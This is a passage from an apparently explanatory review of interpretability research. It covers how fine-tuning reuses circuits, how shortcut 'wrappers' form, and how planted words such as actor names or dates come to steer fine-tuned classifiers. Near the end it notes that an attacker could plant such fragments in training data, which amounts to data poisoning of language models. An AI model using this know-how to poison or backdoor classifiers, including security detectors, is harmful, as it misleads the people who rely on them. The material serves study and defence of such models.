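The change rate also counts every change between successive checkpoints. A connection that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though the final circuit is the same as the first. The rate can therefore overstate the net difference between the circuits at the start and end of training.

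There are two reasons to think that some of the changes are real. The number of changes fell as training went on and accuracy improved, whereas pure measurement noise should have stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues also put the changes to practical use. They identified the five layers whose connections had changed most and gave those layers a higher LoRA rank, and thus more trainable numbers, in a fresh training run. As a control, they gave the same extra capacity to five random layers:

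| Task | Before training | Extra capacity in most-changed layers | Extra capacity in random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

Choosing the most-changed layers helped on every task, though the gain was large on only two. Wang and colleagues also set separate learning rates for the chosen layers, which may explain some of the gain. The result suggests that changed connections mark the layers where training is useful. It doesn't show that those layers now contain a different mechanism, because strengthening an old one would also require trainable parameters in the right layers.

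A more direct test would be to run the base model's connections, unchanged, inside the tuned model. If they produced most of the tuned model's accuracy, fine-tuning would have added to a surviving circuit. If they failed, "new circuit" would be the better description. Comparing lists of connections can't distinguish these cases.

### Similar activations, different features

Researchers can also look beyond components and connections. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared the information in the residual stream before and after tuning. Chopra took the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which had already had instruction training, and fine-tuned separate copies on sentence reasoning, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools.

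One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The activations before and after tuning had a similarity of at least 0.96 across all the tasks and the three layers tested. Even with a similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length.

The other measure used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as a bullet point or a polite greeting. Chopra used a dictionary of 262,144 features that Google had fitted to the model before this tuning, and compared the lists of active features:

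| Training task | Similarity of activations, layer 22 | Similarity of features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence reasoning | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The features changed much less in layer 7, where similarity stayed above 0.87. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the earliest layers of their arithmetic circuits changed least.

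Chopra treats any change in the features as a real change in the model's representations. But a feature in this dictionary switches on only when its signal passes a threshold, so a small shift in an activation can turn several features on or off. A dictionary fitted to the model before tuning may also describe the tuned model badly. Measuring how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the tuned model's activations would show how much of the fall comes from it.

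Chopra also reports that training disturbed features unrelated to the task. In layer 22, features about computer code were the largest group among those most affected, making up five of 20 for the mathematics training and four of ten for the sentence-reasoning training. These samples are small, so they only weakly support a general claim about code.

None of these measurements tests whether the changed features affect the model's answers, so they can't establish that a circuit changed. They do show why a small change in activations is poor evidence that the circuit stayed the same.

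### Two searches of one model can find different circuits

Comparing circuits before and after tuning assumes that two searches of an unchanged model would find much the same circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this assumption on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence. After seeing A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, a model should answer D.

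The researchers kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. They used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, and ran three searches for each with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits in total. The search method, ACDC, tests connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

Circuits for common and rare words looked different, but in the largest model nearly all of the difference came from variation between searches. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of all the connections that appeared in either, and two from separate searches within the same band shared only 38.5%. A researcher who had searched once per band might have mistaken the difference for evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

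The circuits also worked across bands. Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. These additions improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own band in the largest model, and 81% as much in the smallest. The researchers call this mismatch between where connections are found and where they help "phantom specialization". Their explanation is that a model often has several routes that do the same job, and tiny differences in the data decide which of them the search keeps.

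This result would mean little if the tests couldn't detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copied a word from the prompt, and under the other it ignored the prompt and used a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The same search and tests then gave a very different result:

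| Circuits compared | Connections shared | Do connections specific to one condition help the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, common and rare words | 37% | Yes, 97% as much as their own |
| Small transformers, copying and memorised table | 21% | No |

The transfer test shows that only the second pair uses different mechanisms, whereas overlap alone would make both pairs look different. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked for words of any frequency.

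This weakens the case for new circuits in arithmetic but doesn't refute it. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. Wang and colleagues also reserved a set of problems for finding circuits, and using the same problems at every checkpoint would remove one source of noise. Their result still needs to be compared with repeated searches at a single checkpoint, on fresh problems each time, because only change beyond the variation among those searches is evidence of what training did.

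The choice of search method adds further uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. On the copying task in the four larger models, ACDC's circuits reached 88% to 96% accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG may suit arithmetic better, since Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness above 70% there, but the two methods don't select the same connections.

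### Why a good score can mislead

Makou and colleagues also found that the same circuit's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers isolate it. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions achieved 12% accuracy when every other connection carried corrupted information. When the components at the start of those connections could use all their outgoing connections, accuracy rose to about 97%.

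Prakash and colleagues used the more permissive kind of test on the box circuit. They disabled heads outside the circuit but let its 72 heads communicate by any route, so the circuit would still have passed if fine-tuning had extensively changed the connections between those heads. Their result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because a model can keep the same heads while the connections between them change.

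An isolated circuit can even do better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to GPT-2's name circuit and added a short sentence to the prompt, such as "Mary was happy". Both names now occur twice, so a circuit that works by rejecting the repeated name should fail. In a further version, the right name occurs three times:

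| Prompt | Margin of full model | Margin of isolated circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit's success was a side effect of isolating it. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition receive information about both names. The test had cut every path into these heads except the one from the second mention of the wrong name, so they could reject only that name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking". The effect is also a reason for caution about the 77% that Goat's heads scored in Llama-7B, because disabling the other heads may have removed interference present in the full model.

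Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts and found every component of the original circuit, along with 92% of the connections for the first variant and 85% for the second. The full model's margin still fell by 39% on the first variant and 65% on the second. The added sentences didn't change the correct answer, so this is a small example of a rewrite that weakens a decision without replacing the circuit behind it. Finding that a classifier uses the same heads on canonical and rewritten inputs doesn't show that it handles both equally well.

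### When "inherited" is a matter of fact

Some evidence of inheritance doesn't depend on how one counts. The box study found that the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit still track boxes when they run alone in Vicuna, and that Llama-7B can use Goat's activations. If fine-tuning had built a separate circuit from other heads, the original heads should have scored near zero, as random sets did. The name study provides similar evidence, since the original components produced most of the tuned model's margin.

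Whether a circuit counts as the same or new after fine-tuning depends on whether one compares components or connections. After arithmetic training, most components stayed but many connections changed. The percentages also depend on the search method and on how many connections the researchers decided to keep. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) adds that models from different families, at around one billion parameters, achieve the same ability by different mechanisms. A task evidently doesn't force one circuit on every model, so close functional similarity between a tuned model and its base is better evidence that the tuned model inherited its circuit.

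The PowerShell case falls between these kinds of claim. Fetterman's searches led to the same early head and to layer 12 in both models, but nobody has yet shown that either model can use the other's activations there. The difference in how the heads within layer 12 rank is even less certain, because repeating the search on one model might also change the order.

Fine-tuning may have changed the model's decision even if a transfer test succeeds. The GPT-2 heads that learned to name the wrong person were inherited from the base model. Fine-tuning could also leave every component of the old circuit intact and add a small mechanism that overrides it, which some researchers call a wrapper.

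## A counting task with a planted coincidence

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed the wrapper to explain how fine-tuning can change what a model does while leaving its old skills in place. They used models so small and simple that they knew in advance what each one could do. They planted a coincidence in the fine-tuning data and checked whether the models learned the task or the coincidence.

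Suppose a model can count the a's in a string of letters, and someone fine-tunes it to count the b's. Every training string happens to contain exactly three more b's than a's, so the model can answer all of them correctly by counting the a's and adding 3. On a string with 2 a's and 5 b's it answers 5, which is right. On a string with 2 a's and 4 b's it also answers 5, which is wrong, and no training string would have exposed the mistake.

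### Strong and weak relevance

Jain and colleagues divide each input into a part that specifies the task ("count the a's") and a part that holds the data (the string). A model has a capability if, for every input that specifies the task, a linear formula applied to its activations at some layer gives the right answer. This can be any layer, so a model can have a capability that never shows in its output.

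If f is the function that the capability computes, fine-tuning may add a second function g on top of it:

answer = g(f(data))

In the example, f counts the a's and g adds 3. The capability is *strongly relevant* to the new task if g(f(data)) is right for the whole task, and *weakly relevant* if it is right only for the fine-tuning sample. Counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's because adding 3 gives the right answer only for the strings someone happened to collect. When the capability was weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to a few components in the later half of the model, and in those cases they call g a wrapper.

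Their example from ordinary language is continuing a film review in the same tone. Recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant. Such words usually appear in bad reviews, but they also occur in phrases like "definitely not bad". Similarly, recognising the name of a PowerShell command would be weakly relevant to detecting malicious scripts.

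### Compiled models and trained models

Jain and colleagues built the first group of models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program counts a's, so the researchers knew exactly what each model could do and how. Each model has three blocks with one attention head per block. They fine-tuned the models to count b's in strings where the number of a's and the number of b's differed by a constant.

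The weights of a compiled model look nothing like those that training produces, so the second group of models learned their skills through training. Jain and colleagues generated strings from an artificial grammar, a set of rules that replaces symbols with other symbols at random until only letters remain. They trained transformers with about three million parameters on five tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in the last 40 positions or finding where it occurs. During this pretraining, they controlled how often the counting task asked for a's, b's or c's. The planted coincidence in the fine-tuning data was that there was one more b than there were a's, so a model could get the number of b's by counting the a's and adding 1.

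Jain and colleagues used the grammar models to separately vary how often the coincidence held in the fine-tuning data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and how well the model could count b's before fine-tuning.

### How strong the coincidence has to be

The first results come from a model that had seen very little b-counting, which made up 0.1% of its counting examples. It got 27.1% of b-counts right before fine-tuning. The table gives its accuracy after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on strings where the coincidence does not hold:

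| Training strings with the coincidence | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

The models in the bottom row scored at least 99.9% on strings where the coincidence holds, so they would have appeared nearly perfect on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data.

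Scores of exactly 0% on strings without the coincidence are what we would expect if the model uses the shortcut of answering "one more than the number of a's", because that answer is always wrong on those strings. A model that guessed would sometimes be right, and this one was right 27.1% of the time before it was trained to count b's.

A higher learning rate helped as long as some training strings broke the coincidence. With tiny adjustments, the weights can't change much in 10,000 steps, but adding 1 to an existing count requires only a small change. Larger adjustments let the model learn to count b's properly in that many steps, and doing so improved its predictions on the exceptions. Without exceptions, nothing in the data favours the right rule over the shortcut. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about fine-tuning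 in general, that the updates can't separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it.

One might expect a model that can already count b's to be safe, since it has no need of a shortcut. At the middle learning rate, that held only while the coincidence was imperfect:

| Share of b-counting in pretraining | b-counts right before fine-tuning | After, coincidence in 80% of strings | After, coincidence in all strings |
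|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.6% |

The last column is probably the most worrying result for anyone who fine-tunes classifiers. Two models that counted b's almost perfectly lost most of that ability because of training meant to improve it, even though every training label was correct. The smallest learning rate reduced the loss, leaving them at 30.5% and 73.9%. So a model can learn a shortcut in place of a skill it already has, as well as when it lacks the skill.

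The ability to count b's protects a model against an imperfect coincidence, and the share of b-counting examples in pretraining matters only because it helps the model learn that skill. When Jain and colleagues cut pretraining from 200,000 steps to 50,000, the model with 10% b-counting got only 15.8% of b-counts right before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at the smallest learning rate, with the coincidence in 80% of strings, it got 12.3% right, compared with 99.3% for the fully pretrained model with the same mix.

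Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, made a similar comparison by planting correlations in 10% or 90% of language models' training data. They tried three training methods on tasks that included mathematics and answering questions about documents. Performance was often worse at 90%, but not always. The counting results suggest that the effect might be inconsistent because, at 90%, one example in ten can still correct the model. When the compiled counter was trained at a learning rate of 0.01, its accuracy on examples without the coincidence was 97.0% if the coincidence held in 80% of the training data, 39.3% at 90% and 0.2% at 100%.

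### Removing the wrapper

The tuned models' accuracy shows that they follow the shortcut, but they could do so with a new mechanism unrelated to the old a-counter. Jain and colleagues looked for the old counting skill in three ways.

In a pruning experiment, the researchers took a model fine-tuned to count b's and asked it to count a's, which it now did badly. For each neuron, they multiplied the weights by the gradient of the error on a-counting to get a rough estimate of how much the neuron was hurting performance. They then set the neurons with the highest estimates to zero. In models tuned at a low learning rate with little earlier training on b-counting, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored a-counting, and accuracy on b-counting fell correspondingly. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised a-counting accuracy by more than 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained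 the planted coincidence.

Deleting neurons adds no information, so it is hard to see how it could restore a counter that training had erased. Some improvement is unsurprising, though, because the procedure picks neurons whose removal should help a-counting. Jain and colleagues also checked that the pruned compiled model still gave a range of counts, so it did not score well by always giving one common answer.

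Jain and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of each of the six blocks in a fine-tuned grammar model to read off the number of a's. In most cases, this worked about as well as it did before fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues caution that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. The test is also somewhat circular. Jain and colleagues define a capability as something a linear readout can find, so a successful probe shows by definition that the capability survived, whether or not the model uses it.

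A more telling result, in the appendix, is that the probes recover the number of a's more accurately from models whose fine-tuning data contained the coincidence more often. If the tuned model computes its answer from the a's, it has to keep that count accurate, and fine-tuning rewards that accuracy more when the coincidence is more reliable.

**Reverse fine-tuning.** They took models that had spent 10,000 steps learning to count b's and trained them to count a's again. For comparison, they took a model whose original training was in counting b's and taught it to count a's for the first time:

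| Starting model | Steps until it counted a's well |
|---|---|
| Could once count a's, and could also count b's before fine-tuning | 100 to 1,000 |
| Could once count a's, but hardly b's, before fine-tuning | About 3,000 |
| Had never counted a's | 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

Jain and colleagues call this the revival of a capability. The gap is large in the first row, but in the second, where the wrapper account matters most, it is 3,000 steps against 4,500. The step counts somewhat understate the difference because the comparison model needed a higher learning rate. Still, on this evidence alone, the a-counter could have been damaged and partly rebuilt, so the case for a wrapper in that row depends more on the pruning.

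They also tried to destroy the skill by training models to answer with the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. These models recovered the skill about as quickly as the others.

### A different way of asking

Jain and colleagues ran another experiment that is directly relevant to what happens when someone rewords an input. They gave the counting task three interchangeable names, each a single token at the start of the prompt. During pretraining, one name appeared with a's, b's and c's, while the other two appeared only with a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, always using the name that had appeared with all three letters.

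The tuned model failed when asked to count a's under the first name. If it had seen enough b-counting in pretraining, it counted them perfectly under either of the other names, so fine-tuning had tied the change to one wording of the request. Models that had seen little b-counting did not count perfectly under the other names, so the change had spread beyond the wording used in training. Probes could still find the number of a's in the middle layers, even under the name that failed.

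### When fine-tuning did more than add a wrapper

The same experiments contain clear cases of new learning. The model that got 27.1% of b-counts right reached 99.8% when the training data had no coincidence and the learning rate was high enough. Adding a constant to the number of a's can't produce that score, so the model must have learned to count b's. The compiled counter's attention patterns show the change. It originally attended only to a's. After training without the coincidence, at a learning rate of 0.01, it also attended to b's. After training with the coincidence, it still attended to a's and almost ignored b's.

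At the highest learning rate, 0.1, training without the coincidence disrupted the compiled counter, and further training at a low rate did not restore its original skill. The claim that fine-tuning leaves capabilities intact therefore applies mostly to fine-tuning at low learning rates. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the paper to rates well below those of pretraining, which most people use for fine-tuning in practice. Unlike the compiled model, the grammar models recovered even from the highest rate tested on them.

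A second compiled task complicates the advice one might draw about learning rates. This model sorts the letters of a string and reports the fifth largest, and fine-tuning asks for the letter at a different rank. The planted coincidence was a constant distance in the alphabet between the two letters. These are the accuracies without the coincidence, after training in which it always held:

| Learning rate | Counting b's | Finding a different rank |
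|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 14.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 37.8% |

At the lowest rate, a perfect coincidence did almost no harm to the ranking model, which scored 91.1% after training without the coincidence. The attention patterns suggest this was because the model kept its sorting step and changed only which position it read from the sorted list. The correct solution required only a small change to an inherited skill, so the shortcut had little advantage. At higher rates, training damaged the sorting step.

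Low learning rates therefore favour whichever solution is closest to the skills the model already has, whether or not it is a shortcut. In the counting task that solution was the shortcut, and in the ranking task it was the right answer. The box-tracking models of Prakash and colleagues, in which heads inherited from the base model accounted for most of the improved performance, look more like the models in the ranking task.

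### Twists in children's stories

To get closer to real language, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each story came with instructions, which sometimes asked for a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, using three kinds of data, and afterwards trained them on stories with twists again. A control model was pretrained only on stories without twists. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect twists classified the stories with 92% accuracy.

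The ranges cover two learning rates:

| Data used to remove twists | Stories with a twist at the start of retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories without twists | 44–69% | 81–88% | 75–81% | 82–94% |
| The same, with foreshadowing labelled as a twist | 31–50% | 81–88% | 50–62% | 75–81% |
| The same, with twists requested but absent | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
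| Control model, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first two methods never really removed the twists, so there was less to revive. The third gives the fairest comparison because its models started at the control's level. They were ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, but it had caught up by 3,000.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. All but one of the 28 are rounded multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on just 16 stories. If so, after 30 steps the models in the third row wrote seven or nine twists and the control wrote five. That difference is too small to be strong evidence.

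Two other measurements from the same models are better evidence. The models' error in predicting the text of stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes detected twists nearly as well after fine-tuning as before, at least at the lower learning rate.

### Larger models

The PowerShell models have nearly 90 times as many parameters as the story models, and no one can list their skills in advance. Apparent losses after fine-tuning are common at a larger scale. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that scores collapsed on at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training task. The wrapper account predicts that much of what seems lost is still in the model.

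*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tested this with a better-designed version of reverse fine-tuning. A model learned one set of facts about people and then trained on another, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the first set fell to about 10%. Brief retraining on half of the first set restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%, or to 96% when done at the end of the second task. The facts in the other half must have survived, because a model can't work out facts about one person from facts about other people. Quick recovery in the counting experiments is more ambiguous, since a model can relearn how to count from fresh examples.

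Learning new facts can also hide such knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and its recall of old facts dropped. They then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Their explanation is that learning the new facts pushes the model's internal states for all the old ones the same way, towards the new answers. The edit could not reverse a slower loss of individual facts that built up as training continued. So fine-tuning both hides old facts and does lasting damage, which is easy to miss early on.

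For behaviour, as opposed to facts, the closest parallel is the tendency of chat models to follow wrong hints. Gupta and colleagues produced this tendency in the Llama-3.1-8B base model without changing any weights, by adding one fixed vector to the activations at layer 12. The shifted model followed wrong hints on 87% of a set of test prompts, compared with 78% for a version with full assistant training. A random vector did not have this effect. Without a hint, the shifted model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fully trained version, so the vector did not reproduce everything that assistant training adds. Still, a change that fits in a single vector is about as minimal as a wrapper could be. This vector acts before the heads that follow the hint and switches them on, whereas the counting wrapper adds 3 after the counting.

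Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found across 13 pairs of models that a fine-tuned model reverts to its predecessor's behaviour when it receives the predecessor's activations partway through its computation. They warn that this doesn't prove the change from fine-tuning is localised.

Examples of a weakly relevant skill are harder to find on real data, but *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one, an attention head in an image model that reads the annotations printed in the corners of chest X-rays. The head did this on 61.5% of the images before any medical fine-tuning and on 62.5% after 15 rounds of full fine-tuning, including 121 of the original 123 images. The annotations followed consistent conventions, so the training data created no pressure against reading them.

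The wrapper account has a theoretical limit. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) proved in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that fine-tuning can add a feature absent from pretraining while keeping all the old ones. Their network has two layers, starts with one nearly unused neuron available for the new feature, and has output weights that adapt infinitely faster than the rest. Large models don't meet these conditions, but the proof shows that fine-tuning doesn't always just reuse existing features.

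Nobody has tested whether Foundation-Sec's misses come from a wrapper. If they do, a short run of training on rewritten `Invoke-WebRequest` scripts should fix the misses on other rewritten scripts much faster than it would in a model that never recognised malicious PowerShell, and deleting a few well-chosen neurons might do the same. The location of the MLPs that Fetterman holds responsible fits this explanation poorly, because they are in the first 13 of 32 layers, while Jain and colleagues found their wrappers in the later half of the model. The counting experiments also depend on knowing which coincidence the data contained, and no one has identified one in Foundation-Sec's training text.

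## Planted words: actor names in film reviews and single injected tokens

Researchers don't have to search for a coincidence in the training data if they plant it themselves. Jain and colleagues did this with strings of letters, and two later studies did much the same with ordinary English. Both later studies tied a label to words that have no bearing on it, fine-tuned language models on the resulting data, and measured how much the models' decisions came to depend on those words.

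### A name in 75 reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues shortened each review in a public collection of film reviews to two sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 to label them positive or negative. In a small share of the 24,862 training reviews, they changed the actor's name. They put one name, such as Tom Hanks, only into positive reviews and another, such as Nicolas Cage, only into negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily and trained separate models on four such pairs.

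For testing, they made three versions of about 10,000 other reviews, one with the original name and one with each planted name. The right label is the same for all three. These are the average accuracies when each planted name had appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews:

| Test reviews | With the "positive" name | With the original name | With the "negative" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
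| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered scores by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, an average of 33.1. Across models, the drop on negative reviews ranged from 24 points with Morgan Freeman's name to 51 with Meryl Streep's. Each pair of names had only one training run at this frequency, so chance could account for some of that difference.

The average loss grew quickly with the number of training reviews that contained the name:

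| Share of training reviews with the name | Approximate number of reviews | Accuracy lost to a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.8 points |
| 0.03% | 7 | 1.7 points |
| 0.1% | 25 | 10.9 points |
| 0.3% | 75 | 33.1 points |
| 1% | 250 | 71.6 points |

(The paper at one point gives its standard setting as 0.03%, or 72 reviews, but 72 reviews are 0.3% of the training set.)

At 1%, the models correctly labelled only about 6% of the reviews with a misleading name. On reviews with their original names, they still scored 77.4%, compared with 77.5% for the models that had seen each planted name two or three times, so an ordinary test set would have shown no difference between them.

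Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the link's purity, the share of reviews with a given name that carry the expected label. In their chart, the loss fell from 33.1 points at 100% purity to 19.2 at 90%, 9.6 at 80% and 3.0 at 70%. In the text, they report a loss of 4 points at 80% purity, with the name in 0.1% of reviews. The chart probably shows results with the name in 0.3% of reviews, because its value at 100% purity matches the one they found at that frequency. If so, seven or eight contradictory reviews were enough to remove about two-fifths of the loss.

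An exception to a shortcut could be an example that lacks the planted word or one that pairs it with the unexpected label. More than 99% of the training reviews contained neither planted name, so GPT-2 had to learn to judge them by their content. It did, but a name still overrode the content when one appeared. Reviews that paired a name with the unexpected label did help. By the same logic, a security model would learn little about how much weight a command deserves from even a large number of scripts that never mention it.

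### How the name reaches the verdict

To trace the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the "negative" name and replaced the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. Path patching between the two versions showed that attention head L11H2 had the strongest direct effect on the margin, followed by L10H10 and L10H6. They call these heads, all in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, label heads. No MLP had much direct effect.

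The researchers ran a second round of patching to find which components supplied the label heads with information. This time the MLPs mattered most, especially the one in the first layer. They propose that the early MLPs turn the tokens of the name into features specific to that actor. A label head at the end of the prompt then attends to the name, reads those features and writes a vector that favours one label. Consistent with this, L11H2 attended more to planted names than to random ones, and its output favoured a label more strongly.

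Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the features stored at a name can't depend on the words after it. If a review mentions Nicolas Cage and then praises the film, the praise can't change what the label head reads at his name.

"Decision" slightly overstates the head's role, because its output is only one term in the sum that makes up the margin, and the words of praise can still add their own terms. At 0.3%, just over half of the positive reviews with the "negative" name still got the right label.

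The researchers then tested whether this route was enough to produce the effect. They ran reviews with a random name, but copied in the activations that the planted name had produced along the route from the first MLP through the label heads to the output. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, or 57% of the 19.5-point drop caused by the planted name itself. It raised accuracy on negative reviews by 11.4 points, or 69% of the 16.6-point rise. The test did not include the later MLPs, which may account for some of the remainder.

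The leading heads varied between models, although they were always in the last three layers, and L11H2 was among the top three for each of the other pairs of actors. A component's role in one tuned model's shortcut therefore poorly predicts its role in another's.

The circuit also became more concentrated as the planted name became more common. With 250 examples, a few components accounted for nearly all of the effect, while with two or three examples it was spread over many. This resembles the concentration that Fetterman reports in the PowerShell model, and it suggests that a frequent cue can cause it. But the rarest names lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so the patching experiment had little effect to trace, and some of the apparent spread could be noise.

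### Tracing a head's push back to words

The mechanism suggested a way to find shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance. Eshuijs and colleagues call it head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose output favours one label by more than a set threshold, and then gives each token i the score

score(i) = sum over the selected heads of a(i) × [x(i)W · (u_negative − u_positive)]

Here x(i) is the vector at token i before the head's layer, and W is the matrix that the head applies to the vectors it copies. The expression in square brackets is therefore the push towards "negative" that the head would produce if it attended only to that token. The attention weight a(i) is the fraction of that push that reaches the end of the prompt.

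In an invented example, one head gives "Cage" an attention weight of 0.5 and the push from that token is 4, so the name scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. The same head gives "loved" a weight of 0.05 and the push is −3, so that word scores −0.15. The name dominates the head's output mostly because its attention weight is ten times as large.

Head-based attribution was compared with two established methods, LIME and integrated gradients, on 1,000 reviews, each with a planted name and with a random one. LIME removes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. It ranked planted names above random names about as well as head-based attribution did, but head-based attribution left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. Head-based attribution also takes much less compute, because it needs one pass through the model while LIME needs a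 thousand or more. Integrated gradients did worse. Head-based attribution also picked out a shortcut nobody had planted, a "4/10" rating in the text of a review.

A high score at one position in the text may not be due to the word there. Eshuijs and colleagues give the example of a full stop, where a model may store its summary of a whole sentence. A high score there would look like a shortcut based on punctuation, even though it reflected the whole sentence.

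The method would also need changes to work on Foundation-Sec. It measures only a head's direct contribution to the final margin, which works for heads in GPT-2's last layers. Foundation-Sec's main heads are in layer 12 of 32, so 19 later layers can change how their output affects the margin.

### Disabling the label heads

Since the label heads attended mostly to names, Eshuijs and colleagues tried switching them off in one model. The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6:

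| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with original names | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Loss when a positive review has the "negative" name | 19.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Loss when a negative review has the "positive" name | 40.9 points | 11.3 points |

The repair almost eliminated the effect of the "negative" name but left over a quarter of the effect of the other name. The chosen heads suited the "negative" name better, perhaps because most of the patching used it.

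The repair did not hurt performance on ordinary reviews. Either these heads contributed little to judging a review's content, or other heads took over when they were removed. Eshuijs and colleagues mention the second possibility as a reason for caution, because later heads could also take over the shortcut.

This kind of repair works only if the model doesn't need the heads that carry the shortcut for the rest of the task. Disabling the main layer-12 heads in the PowerShell model would probably make it miss more malicious scripts, because those heads carry most of the evidence that a script is malicious.

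### What the actor study leaves open about inheritance

The experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues shows how a token-level rule can work inside a fine-tuned model. Because they did not examine GPT-2 before fine-tuning, it does not show whether training built the rule from components that already served a similar function.

The label head L10H10 is also the backup head that Chhabra and colleagues saw become a regular name mover. This may mean that the head already handled names and acquired a new use, but one match among the few dozen heads in the last layers is weak evidence.

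The association between a name and a label, however, was probably new. GPT-2's original training data must have mentioned these actors, and the model could have learned to associate some of them with good or bad films. But when each planted name had appeared in only two or three fine-tuning reviews, models lost just 0.8 points when a misleading name appeared. A strong existing association should have caused a larger drop.

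The model therefore most likely inherited its way of reading names from GPT-2 and learned to link those names to labels during fine-tuning. Running the same patching experiment on untuned GPT-2 would test whether the way of reading names is inherited. Fine-tuning with the names' roles swapped would test whether the link is new, because a link that didn't depend on earlier training should be equally easy to learn in either direction.

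### One date decides nearly every review

The actor's name was a rare cue in the training data. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied much more common ones. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags (the formatting codes of web pages) into training examples of one class, then fine-tuned models with LoRA. Careless cleaning can leave such fragments in real data, and an attacker could also plant them.

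In the most extreme case, every training review with one label contained a date and no other review did. The researchers then inserted a date into all 25,000 test reviews:

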